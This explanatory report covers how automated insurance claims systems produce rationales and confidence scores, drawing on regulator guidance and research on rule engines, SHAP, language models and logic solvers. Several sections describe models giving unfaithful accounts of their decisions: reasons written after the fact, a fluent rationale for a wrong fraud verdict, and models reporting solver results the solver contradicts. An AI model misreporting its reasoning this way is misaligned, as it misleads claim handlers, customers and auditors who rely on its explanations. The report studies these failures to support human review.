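# Explaining automated insurance claims decisions: written rationales and confidence scores for claim handlers

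## How a claim is decided and where a model's explanation is used

Automated claims handling is the use of computer models to sort, assess or decide insurance claims, which are requests for payment under a policy after a loss. At most insurers, a claim handler still makes the final decision on disputed or expensive claims. The handler is an employee or agent who assesses the claim and approves, reduces or denies it. American insurers call handlers adjusters or examiners. When a model advises the handler, the screen may show a rationale, a short written statement of the reasons for the model's recommendation, and a confidence score, a number meant to convey how likely the recommendation is to be right.

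### From notification to payment

The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Post-Disaster Claims Guide* (2026) describes how a homeowner's claim is handled. The owner first reports the damage and briefly describes what happened. A handler then visits, takes photographs and measurements, and works out what the owner can repair, what needs replacing, and what the work will cost. Next, the handler checks whether the policy covers the damage, subtracts the deductible (the part of the loss that the policyholder bears), and applies any limit on the amount. The insurer then makes an offer. After a large loss, the insurer pays in several installments, and most people need at least 18 to 24 months to rebuild after a major disaster.

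This routine contains four separate questions, and a claim can fail on any of the first three. *InsClaimBench* (2026) sets them out formally. It is a collection of 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims that researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities built to test language models.

The handler first checks whether the policy was in force and whether the claimant qualifies under it. The handler then establishes what happened and whether it caused the loss in the claim. Next, the handler applies the policy's conditions to those facts, along with any terms that remove or restore cover. The final step is to work out how much the insurer owes.

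Each question breaks down further into atomic rules, the benchmark's term for propositions that a reader of the claim file can mark true or false. Applying one clause may require several. For a clause on non-disclosure, the handler has to decide whether the customer gave truthful information, whether any omission was intentional or grossly negligent, whether it affected the insurer's decision to offer cover, and whether the insurer knew the truth anyway.

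Much of the difficulty sits in exclusions and exceptions. An exclusion is a policy term that removes cover. An exception is a term that restores it in stated circumstances. A health policy might exclude dental treatment, say, except where an accident made the treatment necessary. In the benchmark's logic an exclusion blocks payment only when four things hold together:

X = e AND k AND v AND (NOT z)

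Here e means that the facts the exclusion describes are present, k means that those facts have the required connection to the loss, v means that the exclusion is legally and contractually effective, and z means that an exception applies. A handler who has established e has found a relevant exclusion, but still has to establish k and v and rule out z before the exclusion is a reason to deny the claim.

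### A worked medical claim

*InsClaimBench* includes one medical claim with every step filled in. A customer submits a bill for 24,000 yuan. The event fell within the policy's waiting period, a time, usually at the start of a policy, when the insurer does not pay for certain events. An exclusion also matches the facts, so on a quick reading there seem to be two reasons to deny the claim.

| Stage | What the file establishes | Result |
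|---|---|---|
| Contract and eligibility | The claimant qualifies and the cover is in force. The event falls within the insurance period. No disclosure failure bars the claim. | Pass |
| Event and causation | A covered medical event occurred. The expenses relate to it and are reasonable and necessary. The event fell in the waiting period, but an accident exception applies. | Pass |
| Coverage and exclusions | The hospital, the location and the types of expense qualify. No statute bars payment. One exclusion matches the facts, but its own exception applies. | Pass |

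The waiting-period condition passes if the event fell outside the period, an accident exception applies, or the policy waives the period for another reason. Only the accident exception applies here, so the condition passes. For the exclusion, e, k and v are all true, but z is also true, which makes X false. The claim is payable only if all three stages pass, and they do.

The exceptions can change the decision. If the event had been an illness and the policy had no waiver, the claim would have failed at the second stage and the insurer would have owed nothing. Yet "the event fell within the waiting period" would be true of both the illness claim and the accident claim. A rationale that gave only that sentence would be accurate, but a handler who relied on it to deny the accident claim would be wrong.

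The amount takes two more steps. Of the 24,000 yuan, 2,000 falls outside the types of expense that the policy covers, and the customer's other compensation already accounts for 10,000:

24,000 − 2,000 − 10,000 = 12,000

The policy's benefit schedule reimburses the first 10,000 of eligible expense at 50% and everything above that in full:

(0.5 × 10,000) + (1.0 × 2,000) = 7,000

The policy limit and any advance payment can also change what the customer receives. If only 6,500 yuan remains under the limit, the benefit is 6,500. If the insurer has already advanced 1,000, the benefit stays at 7,000 but the transfer is 6,000, so the amount on the customer's bank statement matches neither the bill nor the benefit. Handler errors can change the payment too. If the handler had overlooked the 2,000 yuan of uncovered items, the eligible expense would have been 14,000 and the payment 9,000, because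 the policy pays eligible expenses above the first 10,000 in full.

### What models do with a claim

Insurers use models at several points in this process. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state supervisors coordinate their work, has drafted a questionnaire to help examiners find out how an insurer uses AI, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Its claims examples include assigning claims to handlers, fast-tracking simple ones, analysing images, estimating losses and detecting fraud. Such uses are common. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* reports rates of AI in production of 62% for claims adjudication and 70% for fraud detection.

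Some models only sort claims, sending a cracked windscreen to a fast queue and a house fire to a senior handler. Others extract dates, diagnoses and sums from documents, or summarise the file. A fraud model scores each claim, and claims with high scores go to an investigator. A recommending model proposes an outcome, often with an amount. Some systems pay or refuse the claim with no handler involved.

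The NAIC draft sorts AI systems into three categories by the role left to a person. A "support" system provides information without suggesting a decision. An "augmentation" system suggests an answer or gives advice to a human who decides. An "automation" system operates without human intervention. By these definitions, a file summary is support and a recommendation to deny a claim is augmentation.

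The labels are harder to apply in practice. A fraud score is support if the handler sees it and may ignore it. But if a high score automatically holds the payment until an investigator is free, the system has already made an adverse decision, a term that covers delaying a claim or referring it for fraud investigation as well as denying or reducing it. A summary can also determine the outcome, even if it suggests nothing. If a model summarised the medical claim above and left out the record of the accident, the handler would see no exception to the waiting period.

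Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers, made a similar point about stakes to an NAIC working group in August 2026. According to the published minutes (NAIC, 2026), he treated the type of system and the weight of the decision as separate matters. Preparing claim summaries for handlers is still assistance, but the output matters enough to need proper human review. He reserved the strictest controls for "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, when they route and pay claims, because one error can set off others before anyone steps in. He added that agentic AI in insurance remained mostly in early pilots, and that the deployments he saw were largely in lower-stakes roles such as answering frequent questions.

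### Advising and deciding

How an explanation is used depends on whether a handler decides the claim with the model's help or the model decides it automatically. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Insurance Domain* (Koster, Kosman and Visser, 2021) lists questions for Dutch insurers to ask about their own systems, including whether an application advises its user or acts autonomously. The distinction matters because incorrect logic in an autonomous system can produce wrong decisions that go unnoticed, which the insurer then has to correct afterwards.

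When a model advises, the handler reads its rationale before deciding, so the rationale can affect the decision. It should be short enough to read on a working day and specific enough to check in less time than the handler would need to assess the claim from scratch. In the medical claim, it should point to the record of the accident and the clause containing the exception.

When a model decides a claim alone, nobody reads its rationale before the decision takes effect. The rationale's value as a record depends on whether the insurer keeps it, whether it describes what the system did at the time, and whether anyone later reads it. Complaints will reveal some wrong denials, but overpaid customers have no reason to complain, so the insurer also has to check a sample of approved claims to find overpayments.

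The difference between the two arrangements depends as much on handlers' behaviour as on design. If a handler accepts every recommendation, the model is in effect deciding, even if the procedure manual says the handler decides. Imsirovic's test, in the NAIC minutes, was whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. A rationale can supply some of the information, but not the time or authority.

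### Three readers of one explanation

Koster and colleagues also ask insurers to list who needs an explanation and why. They name six roles, including the system's operator, its examiner and the "decision-subject". The three readers who matter most for a claims decision are the handler, the customer, and the auditor or supervisor who checks the insurer's conduct.

The handler must be able to find the model's mistakes before they reach the customer. That requires reasons tied to details of the claim, such as a clause, invoice or date, and a practical way to disagree. Regulators have started to ask whether reviewers have such a way to disagree. According to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), Version 7.0 of the NAIC questionnaire has examiners consider whether the reviewer is qualified to evaluate the tool, whether they can really reverse,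 modify or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and are recorded.

The customer has to be able to tell what went wrong and what to do next. The Illinois Department of Insurance advises policyholders to ask for any denial in writing, and it describes remedies for different disputes. Appraisal, in which two appraisers compare their estimates, determines only costs, not coverage, so a customer choosing a remedy needs to know whether the insurer rejected the cause of the damage or the price of the repair. In the medical claim, a customer whose denial letter cites the waiting period but not the accident exception may not know to send proof of the accident.

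An internal auditor or a public supervisor usually arrives months later and wants to reconstruct the decision and compare it with thousands of others. One fluent paragraph doesn't help much with either task. The NAIC draft includes a question about how an insurer ensures explainability in models that recommend or make decisions. For high-risk models, it also calls for the version number, the known limitations, the date of the last test and whether the model automates, augments or supports decisions. Much of that information would be useless to a customer, and a handler with forty open files would probably skip it. A single explanation written for all three readers is likely to serve at least one of them badly.

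### What the handler sees

The mock-up below shows how the medical claim might appear on a handler's screen. The clause numbers, documents and confidence score are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Pay 7,000 yuan |
| Confidence score | 0.91 |
| Rationale | The event fell within the waiting period, but the hospital record shows an accidental injury and clause 4.2 lifts the waiting period for accidents. The exclusion in clause 7.3 matches the facts; its exception applies. Of the 24,000 yuan bill, 2,000 is outside cover and other compensation accounts for 10,000. The benefit schedule gives 7,000 on the remaining 12,000. |
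| Where to check | Hospital record, page 3; policy clauses 4.2 and 7.3; itemised bill; statement of other compensation |
| Status | Advice only. The claim handler makes the decision. |

The handler can check each statement in this rationale against a document. But the rationale does not cover disclosure or whether the policy was in force, and the handler cannot tell from the screen whether the model checked those points and found no problem or did not check them at all.

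*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, told its participants that a certainty of 99% indicates very high confidence that the system's verdict is correct, and 1% very low confidence. That definition works for a verdict of true or false. The score on the claims screen is harder to interpret because it appears beside two outputs, the decision to pay and the sum of 7,000, which can be wrong separately. The language models that *InsClaimBench* tested were right about the decision more often than about the decision and the amount together.

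*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype with a similar layout but even more confusing numbers. The prototype writes reports for claims and billing staff, and was tested on synthetic American hospital claims. The sample report opens with a note that a human reviewer makes the final decision, then gives a predicted outcome, the main factors behind it, passages from policy documents and recommendations. It puts the probability of denial at 79.8% and its "overall confidence" at 0.87. The first figure comes from a statistical model trained on past claims. The second comes from a language model grading its own report, which it scored 0.88 for quality of information, 0.92 for relevance and 0.81 for completeness. A hurried reader could easily mistake 0.87 for the chance that the prediction is right.

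The drivers in the same report also differ from the reasons in the worked claim. The strongest driver towards denial was the claim's 55 days in processing, longer than 92% of claims, and another was its filing in June. Both may help to predict what an insurer will do, but neither answers any of the four questions a handler has to settle before refusing to pay.

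## How a written rationale is produced

An automated system can produce the rationale "the event fell within the waiting period" in four ways. A rule engine can print it from a template. A language model can write it to explain a statistical score, or can read the claim file and write the decision and the reasons together. A program can also derive the decision from a policy that a language model has translated into formal logic. The handler sees the same words in each case, but how much they reveal about the decision depends on how they were produced.

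### Rules that fill a template

A rule engine is a program that compares the data fields of a claim with a list of if-then rules. A rule fires when all its conditions hold. The insurer writes a sentence with blanks for each rule, and the engine fills the blanks from the claim. For the waiting period in the medical claim, an invented rule and its template might look like this:

IF days_since_start < waiting_days AND accident = no AND waiver = no THEN deny

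"The event fell on day [days_since_start] of a [waiting_days]-day waiting period. No accident or waiver applies."

The engine takes structured fields and returns a decision, a list of the rules that fired and a sentence filled in from a template. The same conditions trigger the denial and the sentence, so the handler learns which rule decided the claim, as long as somebody updates the template whenever the rule changes.

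The fields are the weak point. If the accident field defaults to "no" when left blank, the template produces a statement that no accident occurred. The rules can also be wrong. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a rule engine for American health plans. The engine addresses only whether a plan covers a given procedure code, and a human reviewer makes the determination. A language model writes the rules once for each plan, and the engine then runs without it. For one maternity code, the engine applied a rule on maternity services and showed the reviewer the two matching conditions, pregnancy and maternity.

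On 814 codes across seven plans, the engine was right 87% of the time. In 73.5% of its errors, a rule fired but had the wrong logic, because the language model had left out a relevant attribute when writing it. In the rest, no rule fired. A faulty rule is harder for a reviewer to notice than a missing one, because the conditions on the screen match the procedure, and the reviewer has to read the plan to find what the rule omits.

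### Putting a score into words

A statistical model trained on past claims gives a number, such as a fraud score, and cites no clause. To explain the number, insurers can use feature attribution, which divides a model's score among its inputs. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Its contributions always add up to the score:

score = baseline + sum of the contributions

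The baseline is the model's average score over a reference set of claims. Here is an invented fraud example:

| Component | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 |
| Claim soon after the policy's inception | +0.35 |
| Missing invoices | +0.20 |
| Long tenure as a customer, on other policies | −0.05 |
| **Fraud score** | **0.60** |

SHAP calculates each input's contribution by averaging its effect over the different orders in which the inputs can enter the calculation. Suppose that, before tenure is included, the model gives a score of 0.10 with neither warning sign, 0.40 for an early claim alone, 0.25 for missing invoices alone and 0.65 for both. If the early claim enters first, it adds 0.30 and the invoices add 0.25. If the invoices enter first, they add 0.15 and the early claim adds 0.40. The averages are 0.35 for the early claim and 0.20 for the invoices. Tenure lowers the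 score by 0.05 in every combination, so its contribution is −0.05. Real models have many more inputs, and a faster version called TreeSHAP does the same calculation for models built from decision trees. The software often adds up the contributions in log-odds, a transformed scale for probabilities, so a handler can't always read them as percentage points.

A language model then receives the list of contributions and turns it into a sentence. The numbers leave it a lot of room:

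| Wording | What it adds to the numbers |
|---|---|
| "The score is above average mainly because the claim came 12 days after the policy began and the file contains no invoices." | Nothing |
| "The claimant reported a loss almost as soon as cover began and failed to supply invoices." | A failure by the claimant, although the insurer may never have asked for invoices |
| "The claimant appears to have bought the policy in order to claim for goods they cannot show they owned." | A motive, and a doubt about ownership |

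The 0.35 means that the model scores early claims higher, presumably because more of the early claims in its training data were labelled as fraud. That correlation across thousands of customers is not evidence of what this customer intended. People who move house often buy a policy that week, and they also break things while moving. All three versions also leave out the only factor in the customer's favour, their long tenure.

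Attribution can't show whether the model learned a real pattern either. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found an example in PaySim, a synthetic set of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. The change in the sender's balance matched the transaction amount almost exactly in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, but in only 21.3% of legitimate ones. The simulator that generated the data probably caused this difference. A model that could use the sender's balances scored 0.998 on average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fraud above legitimate transactions. Without them, the score fell to 0.77. SHAP would probably have correctly listed the balances among the main reasons for the first model's scores, and a language model could then have written a persuasive sentence based on an artefact of the data.

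Sharma also tested having a language model decide whether a transaction was fraudulent, as well as write the rationale. Before giving its verdict, Llama 3.3 70B could look up the transaction, the fraud score with its five largest SHAP contributions, the history of the accounts and the most similar known cases. On 60 borderline transactions, half of them fraudulent, 39 of its verdicts were right. Treating every fraud score of 0.5 or more as fraud gave 43 right verdicts.

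A gap of four cases out of 60 is too small to rank the two methods. They disagreed on eight cases, and in all eight the score pointed to fraud while the language model's verdict was "not fraud". Six of the eight were fraud. One of those six had a score of 0.677, and the money had gone to an account with nine different senders. The rationale described the score as "the strongest piece of evidence", but the verdict went against it because the transaction was more like the closest legitimate example than the closest fraudulent one. Anyone who read only the rationale would have seen a coherent argument for the wrong answer. An insurer can reduce this risk by using the language model only to word the rationale and having a program check that every factor in the text is on the SHAP list with the right sign.

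### What would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, as in "the claim would have been paid if...". A program finds this change by varying the inputs and rerunning the model until the result differs. It usually looks for the smallest change that works.

SHAP contributions are not a reliable way to work out a counterfactual. Suppose the insurer in the fraud example refers every claim scoring 0.40 or more to an investigator. If the program runs the model again with the invoices in the file, the score is 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the claim is not referred. Subtracting the 0.20 for missing invoices from the original 0.60 gives 0.40, which wrongly implies that the claim would still be referred. The two results differ because 0.20 is an average, and missing invoices add 0.25 when the claim is also early.

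For a customer, "we would not have referred this claim if the invoices had been in the file" is more useful than a list of contributions, because it suggests what to send. It also lets the insurer keep the model's details private. The method also works with rules. In the medical claim, a denial for the waiting period could include a note that the insurer would have waived the period for an accident.

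Some counterfactuals are true but useless, such as "if you had bought the policy a year earlier". Several can be true of the same claim, and whoever designs the search decides which one the customer hears. The wording can also overstate what would have happened. In the example, sending the invoices would have avoided the referral, but a handler could still have refused the claim under an exclusion. "Would have been paid" is accurate only if the program tested the whole decision, including the coverage rules.

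### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can work directly from the claim form, medical notes, invoices, letters and policy. Many systems first search the policy for relevant clauses and give the model only those, which can make its answers more accurate. In the health-plan test by Pokharel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right on 82% of codes when it had the whole plan and 92% when it had only the passages picked by a specially trained search model. But if the search misses a clause that contains an exception, the rationale can't include that exception.

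The model then writes a decision, its reasons and the clauses it relies on. It generates the clause numbers the same way as the rest of the text. A simple program can check that a cited clause exists and contains the quoted words, but judging whether the clause supports the decision is much harder.

It also matters whether the reasons come before or after the decision. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token depends on the input and on every token before it. Write d for the decision and r for the reasons. A model that gives its decision first generates the answer with probability

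P(d | file) × P(r | file, d)

and a model that gives its reasons first generates it with probability

P(r | file) × P(d | file, r)

If the model writes its decision before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the decision. A model that has already written "deny" will tend to give reasons that support a denial, whether or not the denial is right. Writing the reasons first lets them affect the decision, so a model that has just written down the accident exception is more likely to apply it. Even then, the model may have been set to deny the claim from the start and have written reasons to match. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually determined the output, and only tests that change the reasons or the file and record what happens to the decision can settle whether it does.

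Reasoning through a claim before answering changes a model's answers. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on travel, electronics and dental insurance claims, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 51% to 66% on travel claims, from 61% to 73% on electronics and from 76% to 92% on dental. But the handler may not see that reasoning. If a product hides it and then prompts the model for a short explanation, the handler reads reasons written after the decision.

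A fluent reading of the policy can also be consistently wrong. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models nine coverage questions about a simplified hospital policy, ten times each. One question concerned an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten his ankle. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, so the exclusion did not apply, but six of the models got the question wrong in every trial. In terms of the formula for the medical claim, they had the exclusion's facts (e) but missed the connection to the loss (k). These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since, but the result still shows that a model can repeat the same mistake each time it is asked.

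### A model that gives actions without reasons

A language model trained on an insurer's own claims can make more accurate recommendations but still produce no rationale. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) used about 2 million car warranty claims from PCMI, a company that makes software for warranty administrators. Each claim has three short texts by a technician: the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the correction (the repair). The researchers further trained, or fine-tuned, a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to generate the correction from the complaint and the cause.

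Human reviewers scored how well the model's output matched the recorded repair in 200 test claims, from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model scored at least 0.8 in 81.5% of cases. The paper's abstract describes this as approximately 80% near-identical matches, which is slightly generous because a score of 0.8 allows minor omissions. On a subset with clearer records, the model scored at least 0.8 in 92% of cases. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 56%, or 64% with stricter instructions, counting only the minority of its answers that contained a usable action.

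The output is a line such as "Corrective actions included: replace tire", with no reasons given. Repair shops almost always replace tyres with sidewall damage, and only 4 of the 2,953 sidewall claims in the data led to a repair. The fine-tuned model proposed a repair in one of the sidewall claims, while the untuned model with instructions proposed 262. Fine-tuning brought the model's recommendations in line with trade practice, but a handler would still have to know that sidewall punctures are generally unrepairable to see why the recommendation was right. Matching past repairs is also a limited test, because a repair that the insurer should have refused would count as a correct answer.

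### Translating the policy into logic

In the last route, a separate program called a solver makes the decision instead of the language model. A model translates the policy into formal rules once, and experts can correct them. For each new claim, a model extracts the facts in the same notation. The solver then works out what follows from the rules and facts, and can list the ones it used. The exclusion formula for the medical claim is already close to a form a solver can use.

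Peer and Stabinger, of the company Otera, built a system of this kind. To show that a policy covers a claim, their solver assumes that it does not and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it returns a small set of rules and facts that together prove coverage. If it finds none, the system treats the claim as not covered, and the solver returns a counterexample, which is a situation that fits all the rules and facts but in which the claim is not payable. A counterexample is much less useful to a claim handler than a proof, yet denied claims are the ones that most need explaining. The system can also give the same denial whether the file rules out an accident or never mentions one.

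The system was right on 73% of travel claims, 74% of electronics claims and 89% of dental claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was about as good overall, better on dental and worse on travel. Accuracy on travel claims rose from 73% to 87% after Peer and Stabinger compared the travel rules with the policy and corrected them by hand, without looking at the test claims. The best language model on its own reached 76.5%. Restoring missing clauses, adding missing concepts and tightening vague definitions each contributed just under five points. The results come from the system's own developers and use private data, but they show a practical advantage in that an expert can find and fix a faulty rule without disturbing the others.

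Kant and colleagues tested the translation step on two health insurance policies: the simplified hospital policy and two infertility coverages from a Stanford student health plan. In the "unguided" trials, the models translated the policy and the questions into Prolog, a logic programming language, without help. In the "guided" trials, experts supplied a list of the facts that a claim can contain. For the larger policy, they also listed existing rules that the new rules could call.

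| Model | Simplified policy, direct answers | Simplified policy, unguided logic | Simplified policy, guided logic | Reproductive technology, guided | Comprehensive infertility, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% | 56% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% | 72% | 47% |
| OpenAI o1 (preview version in the first two columns) | 88% | 89% | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | not tested | not tested | 100% | 58% | 72% |

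Without guidance, most models were less accurate when they translated the policy than when they answered the question directly. Guidance helped on the short policy, but only o1 did well on the two longer coverages. The samples are small, with nine questions on the simplified policy and 20 test cases for the two coverages. The guided trials were also easier because the test claims were already in Prolog, so no model had to extract facts from a messy file.

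The mistakes could have affected claims decisions. In some trials, DeepSeek-R1 joined the simplified policy's exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so a claimant would have lost cover only if, for example, they were hurt as a firefighter and were at least 80. One infertility coverage requires women aged 39 or over to have had a recent hormone test, and takes more of their past results into account from the age of 40. GPT-4o encoded the boundary at 40 but omitted the one at 39. In each case, the solver would have applied the faulty rule correctly and produced a trace that showed no error.

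Exclusions and exceptions also require a way to decide which rule prevails when two conflict. Defeasible deontic logic, a notation for duties, permissions and prohibitions, does this by ranking the rules. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested how well language models translate legal text into this notation, using the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code rather than an insurance contract. The best set-ups reproduced 36 of the 52 rules that experts had written. One of them, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, generated 45 rules to do so. The researchers left out the rankings because the text had few conflicts, so the study did not test the feature an insurer would most want.

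Cross-references also caused errors. One clause let a company close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses. The models created a condition for that compliance but did not connect it to their translations of those clauses, so the permission could never take effect. In an insurance policy, the same error could disable an exception that appears ten pages after its exclusion.

Even experts disagree about how to translate legal text into formal rules. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A trace in formal logic therefore depends on somebody's reading of the contract, even though it looks more objective than a paragraph of prose.

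A logic solver helps most when the facts are easy to state. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) compared a solver with ordinary prompting on several kinds of rules outside insurance. On airline baggage fees, three of the four language models were right at least 94% of the time when a solver did the reasoning, and none exceeded 38% without it. On a workplace conduct policy, the solver made little difference, because the hard part was judging whether the behaviour broke the rule. Insurance policies contain both kinds of terms. A program can count the days since a policy began, but the language model has to judge whether an expense was "reasonable and necessary" before the solver receives that as a fact.

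The system also has to run the solver. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate non-disclosure agreements into logic and then give the result a solver would return. All five sometimes gave a result the real solver contradicted. The models' own answers agreed with the human labels more often than the solver's did (83% against 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6), partly because the models filled gaps in the contract with unstated assumptions. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering" because the answer appears to come from formal logic but doesn't. An insurer that shows handlers a proof should therefore take it from the solver's log, not from a language model's account.

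### Readable models and free text

Some of these difficulties come from explaining a model after the fact, and the alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. A fraud scorecard might give 3 points for an early claim and 2 for missing invoices, subtract 1 for long tenure, and refer any claim with 4 points or more. The claim in the fraud example scores 4. With the invoices it would score 2, which the handler can work out by hand. Because the points are the whole model, explaining a score doesn't require averaging over orderings of the features or trusting a language model's wording.

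The argument for readable models is strongest when the decision harms someone. An explanation of an opaque model simplifies it and will be wrong about some claims, and the handler can't tell which ones. If a scorecard predicts fraud nearly as well, the insurer gains little by accepting that risk. A readable model can still use bad reasons. A scorecard could give points for filing in June, like the denial model in the prototype by Campos and colleagues. But a handler or auditor would see the points at once and could ask for their removal.

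The usual reply is that claim files are mostly free text. Mo and colleagues point out that the facts behind a claim are often in narratives and notes, and that turning these into numerical features discards much of their meaning. The technicians' notes they studied were full of misspellings and shorthand such as "no crank". A person or a program has to read the file to fill in a scorecard column such as "missing invoices". Readable rules can also be less accurate. In the health-plan study, they were right on 87% of codes and the best language models on 94%, although running the rules on 11,000 codes cost $22, compared with at least $4,840 for the language models.

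A common compromise is to use a language model to extract the facts and a readable set of rules to decide the claim. Some opacity remains, because a mistaken fact leads to a mistaken decision however clear the rules are. When Peer and Stabinger kept their corrected travel rules but used a smaller, cheaper model to extract the facts, accuracy dropped from 87% to 76%. An extracted fact is much easier to check than a score, though. If the screen shows "accident: yes" beside a link to page 3 of the hospital record, the handler can check that page.

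## Faithful, supported, sound and merely plausible rationales

A handler can confirm from page 3 of the hospital record that the accident happened, but not whether it affected the model's decision or whether it is a good enough reason to pay under this policy. A rationale can do well on one of these three questions and badly on another.

As before, a rationale is *faithful* if it reports what determined the model's output. It is *supported* if every statement in it appears in the claim file or the policy. It is *sound* if its reasons, assuming they are true, justify the decision under the policy and the law. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing.

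### Each property without the others

Suppose a model wrongly refuses the medical claim, in which an accident exception lifts the waiting period. Each invented rationale below has only one of the four properties. In the first row, the model refused the claim because it misread the filing date. In the other rows, it refused because of the waiting period.

| Reason given for refusing | The one property it has | Why it lacks the others |
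|---|---|---|
| "The customer filed the claim in June." | Faithful | The file shows a July filing, the policy has no rule about filing months, and no handler would accept the reason. |
| "The bill is for 24,000 yuan." | Supported | The size of the bill is no ground for refusal, as any handler can see, and it did not affect the decision. |
| "The policy lapsed before the event." | Sound | The policy was in force, the handler has the certificate on screen, and the model did not rely on a lapse. |
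| "The customer delayed treatment, which made the injury worse." | Plausible | The records show no delay, the policy has no term about one, and the model did not rely on one. |

Most rationales have several of these properties at once. "The event fell within the waiting period" is supported and plausible, and it is faithful if the waiting period caused the refusal. It is not sound, because it leaves out the accident exception.

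A correct decision can also come with an unfaithful rationale. Suppose the model pays a claim and cites the accident exception, but would have paid without the exception because it failed to account for the waiting period. The rationale is supported, sound and plausible, and the customer gets the right amount. But if the next customer claims for an illness during the waiting period, the same error leads the model to approve a payment the insurer does not owe.

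### Why human ratings measure plausibility

The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on explaining language-processing systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often confused the two and should test them separately. They reasoned that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Reviewers can only compare it with what they would have expected. If an insurer asked experienced handlers to rate 500 rationales, the ratings would show how closely the text resembled a handler's reasoning.

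Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as its reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the better-looking explanations, although the highlighting never reflects how the system reached an answer.

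The two researchers also warn against judging explanations against correct answers, since an explanation of a wrong decision should meet the same test as an explanation of a right one. Someone testing a claims model should therefore expect it to decide as its rationale implies, even if the policy provides otherwise. If a model refuses every claim filed in June and gives the filing date as its reason, the rationale is faithful, and the insurer can see what to fix.

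Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, a model's rationales might be faithful enough to rely on for windscreen claims but not for disputed medical ones.

### Checking support and soundness

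To test support, a program can split a rationale into separate statements and look for each one in the file. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *INSEva*, a Chinese insurance benchmark, used this method for answers to customers' questions. A language model divides each answer into at most 20 statements and gives a statement 1 if the source documents support it and 0 if they do not. The score is an average:

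support = number of supported statements ÷ number of statements

The benchmark's "faithfulness" score measures what this report calls support. The source documents can support every statement in an answer even if none of those statements affected the model's output.

The eight models, released in 2024 and 2025, scored between 71% and 87%. GPT-4o scored 82% and DeepSeek-R1 75%. On completeness, the share of statements in a reference answer that also appear in the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, at 88% against 81% for GPT-4o. The reasoning models covered more of what the customer needed but added more unsupported material. On 392 answers, the automatic support score correlated with human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the best standard word-overlap measure.

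The score gives every statement the same weight. The rationale on the mock-up screen for the medical claim contains about eight statements. If clause 4.2, which lifts the waiting period for accidents, did not exist, seven of the eight would still be supported and the score would be 0.875, but the decision to pay would have no basis. An insurer therefore needs to see which statements are unsupported as well as the score.

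A support check also can't detect an omission. A refusal whose only reason is that the event fell within the waiting period scores 1 out of 1, even though it omits the accident exception. A completeness check would catch this, but only on test claims for which an expert has written a reference answer.

Testing a rationale for soundness requires reading the policy. The tester assumes that the stated reasons are true and asks whether they lead to the decision. If a claim is refused because of an exclusion, the rationale has to establish all four parts of the exclusion formula, including that no exception applies. A claims expert can check this, as can a logic solver if someone has accurately translated the policy into logic.

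Neither check requires running the model again. An insurer could carry out both on a rationale written by somebody who had never seen the model, so the checks provide no evidence about faithfulness.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the claim

Testing faithfulness requires changing the claim and running the model again. The tester can change a fact that the rationale relies on and check whether the decision changes. They can also change a fact that the rationale never mentions and that should not matter, and check whether the decision stays the same.

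Suppose the model pays the medical claim and gives the accident exception as its reason for disregarding the waiting period:

| Change to the file | Expected if the rationale is faithful | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital record shows an illness instead of an accident | The model refuses the claim | The model had another reason to pay, or did not apply the waiting period at all |
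| Clause 4.2 no longer contains the accident exception | The model refuses the claim | The model favours accident claims whether or not the policy does |
| The customer has a different postcode | The model still pays 7,000 yuan | The postcode, or something the model associates with it, affects the decision |
| A lawyer now represents the customer | The model still pays 7,000 yuan | Legal representation affects the decision |

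If the model refuses the claim after the first change, the accident record affected its decision in this file. The second change is useful because that result alone does not prove that the model applied clause 4.2.

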